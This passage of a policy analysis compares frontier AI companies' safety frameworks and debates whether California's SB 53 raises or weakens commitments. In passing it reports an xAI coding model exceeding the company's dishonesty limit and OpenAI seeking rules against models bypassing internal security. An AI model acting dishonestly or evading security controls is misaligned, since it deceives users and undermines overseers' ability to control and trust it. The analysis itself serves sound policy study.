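Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of all twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation or explanation and a suggested improvement for each score. They took their standard from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

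Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a late adopter, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Since only three of the twelve companies are early adopters, at least three late adopters must be in the lower half.

The study also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, suppose one company scores 80% on appointing a risk officer and 0% on audits, and another scores 0% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice in each case would average 70%.

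Across all 65 criteria, this imaginary company would score only 54%. The table breaks the result down by the study's four dimensions.

| Dimension | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The combined score is three times the median, so most developers could improve greatly by copying commitments that competitors have already made. It is still far below 100% because some practices are weak at every company. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Companies also tended to describe planned research on loss of control instead of the safeguards that the study's criteria called for.

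Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can do best on governance because they can borrow established practices from other industries. Analysing the risks of frontier AI may require methods that researchers are still developing. A late adopter therefore has less excuse for failing to say who makes decisions than for failing to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

The early adopters do not lead in every area. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described in detail a position similar to a dedicated risk executive. Three late adopters, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The study credits neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind with such a role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

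The study scores companies on the commitments in their frameworks, not on how well those commitments would work or whether the companies keep them, so the percentages do not measure how safe a company is. Other reviewers might also have scored vague wording differently. Siméon Campos helped write both the study and the proposal it uses as its standard. A company that managed risks effectively in a way the proposal does not describe could score badly.

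The study is also becoming dated. It first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in March 2026, before Meta and xAI published their current frameworks. Its scores for the early adopters are based mainly on their voluntary documents. The study refers readers to METR's December list, which includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company has since rewritten that policy. Anthropic's score of 34% is therefore a poor guide to its compliance framework.

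### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has more recent results, though for fewer companies. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies from A to F in each area. The experts used an absolute standard, so one company's poor framework did not improve another's grade.

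| Developer | Group | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Previous overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early adopter | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Early adopter | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Early adopter | C | C | C |
| Meta | Late adopter | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | Late adopter | D | F | D |
| Alibaba | Non-publisher | D- | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Non-publisher | D- | D- | D |
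| DeepSeek | Non-publisher | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Non-publisher | F | F | Not graded |

This panel rated the three early adopters' frameworks highest, but Meta is only one step behind Google DeepMind. The gap between Meta and xAI is bigger. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, so it considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's release in August 2025 of a coding model that exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit is consistent with that assessment.

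xAI's framework earned it a grade only one step above those of Alibaba and Z.ai, which had none. Since the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment, a D for xAI and a D- for Z.ai might describe quite different things.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index 27 days before xAI's rewritten framework took effect. The rewrite made xAI's promise about acceptable risk firmer but removed its published thresholds, so a later panel might not give xAI a better grade.

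Changes in the overall grades may look more significant than they are. The institute averages the experts' grades on a scale where a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a D+ 1.3. OpenAI dropped to a C with 2.28 points, and Meta rose to a D+ with 1.32. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 points (0.3 ÷ 7), and it would have kept its C+.

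The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The experts also chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. This lets them consider matters that a checklist would miss, but makes it harder to trace why one company received a C and another a C-.

The index and the study by Stelling and colleagues divide safety frameworks into the same four parts, so they are not entirely separate sources of evidence. Anthropic came first in both, but a company whose approach did not fit those parts would be at a disadvantage in both.

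The late adopters' documents share their main weakness, how they define thresholds, with those of the early adopters. The institute's grades for the companies differ more than its advice to them. It told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and connect them to levels of risk, and it told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

### Whether companies follow what they write

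Both assessments rely mostly on companies' own documents, so neither can establish whether a developer follows its framework. The institute also surveyed companies about their practices, but xAI did not respond, and the answers it received were self-reported.

A dispute over Google's Gemini models shows why a well-worded framework is not enough. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google committed to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

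When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests by Google had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

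Google said it had tested the update, so it may have kept its promise to do so. But the public had no results to check when people started using the update. If Gallagher is right about the model, Google may also have been late with the transparency report that SB 53 requires when a developer releases a new frontier model.

Companies sometimes disclose their failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

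Outsiders would probably not have discovered Anthropic's three-day delay. Anthropic risked only some embarrassment by admitting it, because the policy was voluntary and SB 53 did not yet exist. A large frontier developer that made the same admission about its compliance framework today would give the attorney general evidence of a violation.

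## Does a legal minimum raise the laggards or lower the leaders?

Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would stop AI developers from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety. Others expected it to change little, because the companies it covers had already published frameworks. The Midas Project argues that such laws push every company's framework towards the weakest text that complies.

Each view is partly right. SB 53 makes it harder for developers to withdraw a promise unnoticed, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. No developer is confirmed to have published its first framework because of the law. It is harder to establish whether the law has lowered the leaders' standards. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, the most prominent retreat of 2026, came eight weeks after the law took effect but probably had other causes.

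### The race to release

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, arguing that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote in a California State Senate press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Assembly Member Alex Bores made the same case for New York's law in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, where he accused the leading companies of undercutting each other on safety and cited his state's minimum standards for cybersecurity as a precedent.

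Suppose two rival developers each need a month to test a new model properly. If only one takes the month, the other reaches customers first, so each is tempted to skip the tests even if both would prefer that everyone ran them. A law that required a month of testing would remove that temptation.

SB 53 requires each company to publish its plans and follow them, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. A company could promise two days of testing and still release its model four weeks early, though customers, journalists and the state could now see that it had chosen to. If none of them reacts, companies have the same incentive to cut testing as before.

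Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its endorsement. It described a level playing field for disclosure and asked for later rules that would require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.

Some people who are wary of heavier regulation support this approach. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stresses that developers must keep providing information after the first framework, through yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports.

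These continuing duties should make it harder for a leader to withdraw commitments quietly. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all weakened some commitments in 2026, but they did so publicly. SB 53 is only part of the reason, because Anthropic had promised to publish its changes before any law required it.

### Companies that were already doing it

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in November 2025 that the companies SB 53 would apply to were "basically already doing these things". Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quoted her on how hard it would be to comply, compared with an earlier bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. Her remark doesn't imply that she thought the law useless. Anthropic also said, when it endorsed the bill, that it would formalise what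 Anthropic and many other developers already did.

The politics of these bills made this outcome likely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice and other texts, found that the strictest proposals had failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

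If legislators negotiate a minimum down to what the leading companies already do, those companies will not change much when it takes effect. Illinois is the main exception, because no developer had committed to anything quite like its yearly audits.

On first publication, the record bears Ji out. It is less clear on content, since xAI and Meta both added commitments on internal use.

The argument also leaves out what companies would have done later. A minimum wage below every current salary raises nobody's pay at first, but it limits how far employers can cut pay later. Measuring SB 53's effect would require comparing companies' frameworks in 2027 or 2028 with the ones they would have had without the law, which nobody can observe.

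### How enforcement can make promises vaguer

Gallagher predicts that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". She bases this mainly on Anthropic, which put its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and wrote a thinner document for the state. She argues that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety tries to minimise its commitments under the law, the others will too.

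The incentive behind her prediction is that once a state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, each precise promise adds some legal risk. If a company makes n promises and has an independent chance p of breaking each one, its chance of breaking at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Framework | Chance of breaking each promise | Chance of breaking at least one | Expected number broken |
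|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precise promises | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Three precise promises | 5% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Ten vague promises | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

The last row shows why vagueness is attractive. A company that keeps all ten subjects in its framework but loosens the wording can reduce its risk by more than if it had deleted seven of them, and a reader who counted headings would not notice the change.

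Real breaches would not be independent, because a rushed launch might break several promises at once. This would lower the chance of at least one breach below 40% but make each bad episode worse.

The fines alone give companies little reason to write vaguely. Even at SB 53's maximum of $1 million for each violation, cutting ten precise promises to three would reduce the expected penalty from $500,000 to $150,000, a trivial saving for a company with over $500 million in revenue. If companies do write vaguely out of caution, they are probably more worried about litigation, publicity and attention from regulators than about fines.

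Some of this risk predates SB 53, because a precise promise could create legal exposure even in a purely voluntary document. American consumer law already prohibits deceptive claims, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on older statutes and alleges that the company broke its own policies.

Some pressures favour precise commitments. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model may want commitments it can write into a contract, although there is little public evidence of how much customers care. Auditors also need commitments they can check. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article, notes that large accounting firms know how to audit a company against stated controls. They could easily check a rule that the head of safety signs off every release, because each sign-off leaves a record, but a promise to apply appropriate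 safeguards would be much harder to check. A company that wants a clean report might therefore prefer the vaguer promise.

The effect of investors is also uncertain. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and almost a third of its filing dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Investors may want to know how the company limits those risks. But a company writes the risk section partly to protect itself from later claims that it hid something, which gives it a good reason to list dangers fully but not to promise specific action against them.

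OpenAI's conduct does not fit the prediction neatly. Chen reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen protections against models bypassing internal security. A company that wanted only the weakest acceptable rules would have no obvious reason to ask for this. However, OpenAI asked soon after the Hugging Face attack, and the new rules would also have bound its competitors.

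### Dean Ball's defence of flexible content

Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, thinks SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a similar worry about SB 1047, saying that its precise tests "would be too rigid" and would soon be out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. *Trust but Verify*, on which Ball was an adviser, adds that regulators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence is meant to help the state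 learn what to require later.

xAI's dishonesty limit is a good example in Ball's favour. If California had written it into law in 2025, every covered developer would now have to pass a test that even xAI has since modified.

But a law can require a precise test without specifying it. California, for example, could require each developer to choose and publish a measurable condition for releasing a model. The Code of Practice comes close to this, since signatories must define their risk levels and justify them to the AI Office.

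Ball's later writing complicates his position. In June 2026, the US government was in effect deciding which powerful models companies could release, through a nominally voluntary testing programme. In *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's view, Ball (2026) complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected officials to keep saying "no" until there was some standard. This supports his doubts about officials' expertise, but it also shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on a standard before a crisis.

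Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. She points to a comparable proposal for AI by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

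Under a draft federal bill described by LawAI, a legal research organisation, independent companies would regularly evaluate whether developers' safeguards are adequate. This would go further than the Illinois audits, which check only compliance.

In the nineteenth century, grain buyers in Chicago had to inspect each wagonload themselves until the city's Board of Trade defined common grades, according to The Korea Times. Safety frameworks have no comparable shared standards, so each company can define "acceptable risk" differently.

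### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic made its change soon after SB 53 took effect, which seems to support the view that enforcement lowers standards, but the company and its staff gave other reasons.

- **Competition.** Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The new policy argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
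- **Distorted judgement.** Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could trigger a very costly slowdown. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.
- **Feasibility.** Karnofsky also argued that nobody can yet achieve the highest level of security against theft, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

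If fear of a fine had led a company to drop a promise, it would not say so publicly, so these explanations are not conclusive. But two facts give better reason to doubt that SB 53 was the cause. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began well before California had a final bill. Anthropic also had a separate compliance framework by the time the policy changed, so weakening the voluntary policy would have done little to reduce its legal risk.

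Microsoft's framework supports the same conclusion, because the version it revised for SB 53 still included its promise to pause. If SB 53 covers Microsoft, the company's lawyers evidently thought it could accept making that promise enforceable.

SB 53 is a more convincing explanation for Anthropic's decision to have two documents than for its decision to weaken one of them.

The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy had an escape clause limited to an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought the commitment was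 binding.

Critics did not accept that this settled the matter. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had defended the original policy, wrote that it had always depended on governments turning such commitments into regulation, and that this now looked very unlikely. On this account, the law required too little. A statute that made every leading developer pause under the same conditions would have removed Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing. SB 53 requires only that companies describe their own conditions, so it gave a company that had promised to pause no protection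 against competitors that had made no such promise.

Williams and Freund therefore conclude that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strict rules. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta replaced its "Stop" rule six weeks later, but its published explanation does not show whether it was following Anthropic, avoiding legal risk or acting for other reasons.

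### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law could make the legal minimum in the states a maximum as well. In autumn 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state AI safety laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Congress should override state laws only if it passes a very strong national standard. He added that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, which no state law provides for.

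Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not contain a very strong standard. The dispute affects how much weight to give Anthropic's support for a legal minimum. A company that wants to stop a race to the bottom does not need to prevent states from setting stricter standards, though it may sincerely think that one national rule would work better than several.

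The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, raises the same issue. As introduced, it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, so a state that found the frameworks too vague could do little about it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. That change would allow such a state to demand more from developers.

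### What disclosure laws did in other industries

Nutrition labelling of salad dressing is a close parallel. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied American sales of dressing before and after labels became compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. Afterwards, the highest-fat dressings lost a significant share of the market.

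The law required fat labels but did not limit fat, and it changed little for producers who already used labels. It hurt the laggards because shoppers could now compare their products with others. That comparison relied on a number that meant the same thing on every bottle, and safety frameworks have no such number.

A disclosure duty can also drive laggards away. Around 1999, the SEC began requiring companies on a lightly regulated American share market to file financial reports. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005) that the cost pushed many smaller companies off that market. Shares in the companies that stayed and started reporting became easier to trade, and companies that had been reporting all along benefited too. An AI developer cannot leave so easily if it wants to train the largest models, but one near a threshold could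 limit a training run to stay below it.

Research on company reports also gives Gallagher's side some support. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), by Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, found that American companies' annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, and that new disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length. The study shows that companies can publish more text under a mandate while giving readers less specific information, though it does not prove that the requirements caused the loss of detail.

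### How to separate legal caution from other causes

It is hard to identify a cause from one company's documents. For example, xAI dropped two numerical limits in June 2026, and at least three explanations are plausible.

| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about SB 53 | The limits had become enforceable | xAI kept them in December 2025, days before the law took effect |
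| A rewrite for the EU | The new text uses the Code of Practice's terms | The Code requires defined risk levels, so it gave no reason to abandon them |
| Dissatisfaction with the tests | xAI had started using a modified version of MASK | It published no replacement limits |

The framework that xAI gave the AI Office could help decide between these explanations. If it still contains numerical limits, xAI probably just stopped publishing them. If it contains none, the company dropped them, and legal caution becomes a more plausible motive. If xAI wrote an explanation of the change under SB 53's 30-day rule, that would also help.

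To estimate the state laws' effect across the industry, researchers could compare changes at covered companies with changes at companies the laws don't reach. Suppose reviewers score every framework on how many of its promises an outsider could check, and the average falls from 40 to 30 at covered companies and from 35 to 31 at the others. The uncovered companies' average fell by 4 points without the laws, so the laws' estimated effect is (30 − 40) − (31 − 35) = −6 points.

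Economists have used this method to study disclosure laws. In 1964, the United States extended its reporting rules to more companies. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares the newly covered companies with ones that already had to report. It finds that shares in the most affected companies did considerably better, which suggests that investors valued the information.

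The comparison would be much weaker for AI. Each group would have only a handful of companies, and the covered ones are at the frontier, where competition is fiercest. If their promises weakened faster, competition rather than the law could be the reason. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver might serve as the uncovered group if their models stay below the compute threshold, but European law may apply to some of them.

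A growing company would be a better test. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2026 and it has trained a large enough model, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, while its staff, models and competitors stay much the same. If it replaced precise promises with vague ones in the weeks before that date, legal caution would be the obvious explanation.

Comparing two documents from the same company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe safeguards more vaguely in the framework they wrote for the law than in their voluntary policies. Competition can't explain that difference, because each company faces the same rivals in both cases. This is the best evidence so far that enforcement discourages precision. But it shows only which document the companies put their precise promises in, and they might not have made more of them without the law.

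Other events will make later changes harder to interpret. CBS News reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside audits and board oversight. If one of these companies strengthens its framework in 2027, it might be responding to the accord, New York's new law or the Hugging Face attack.
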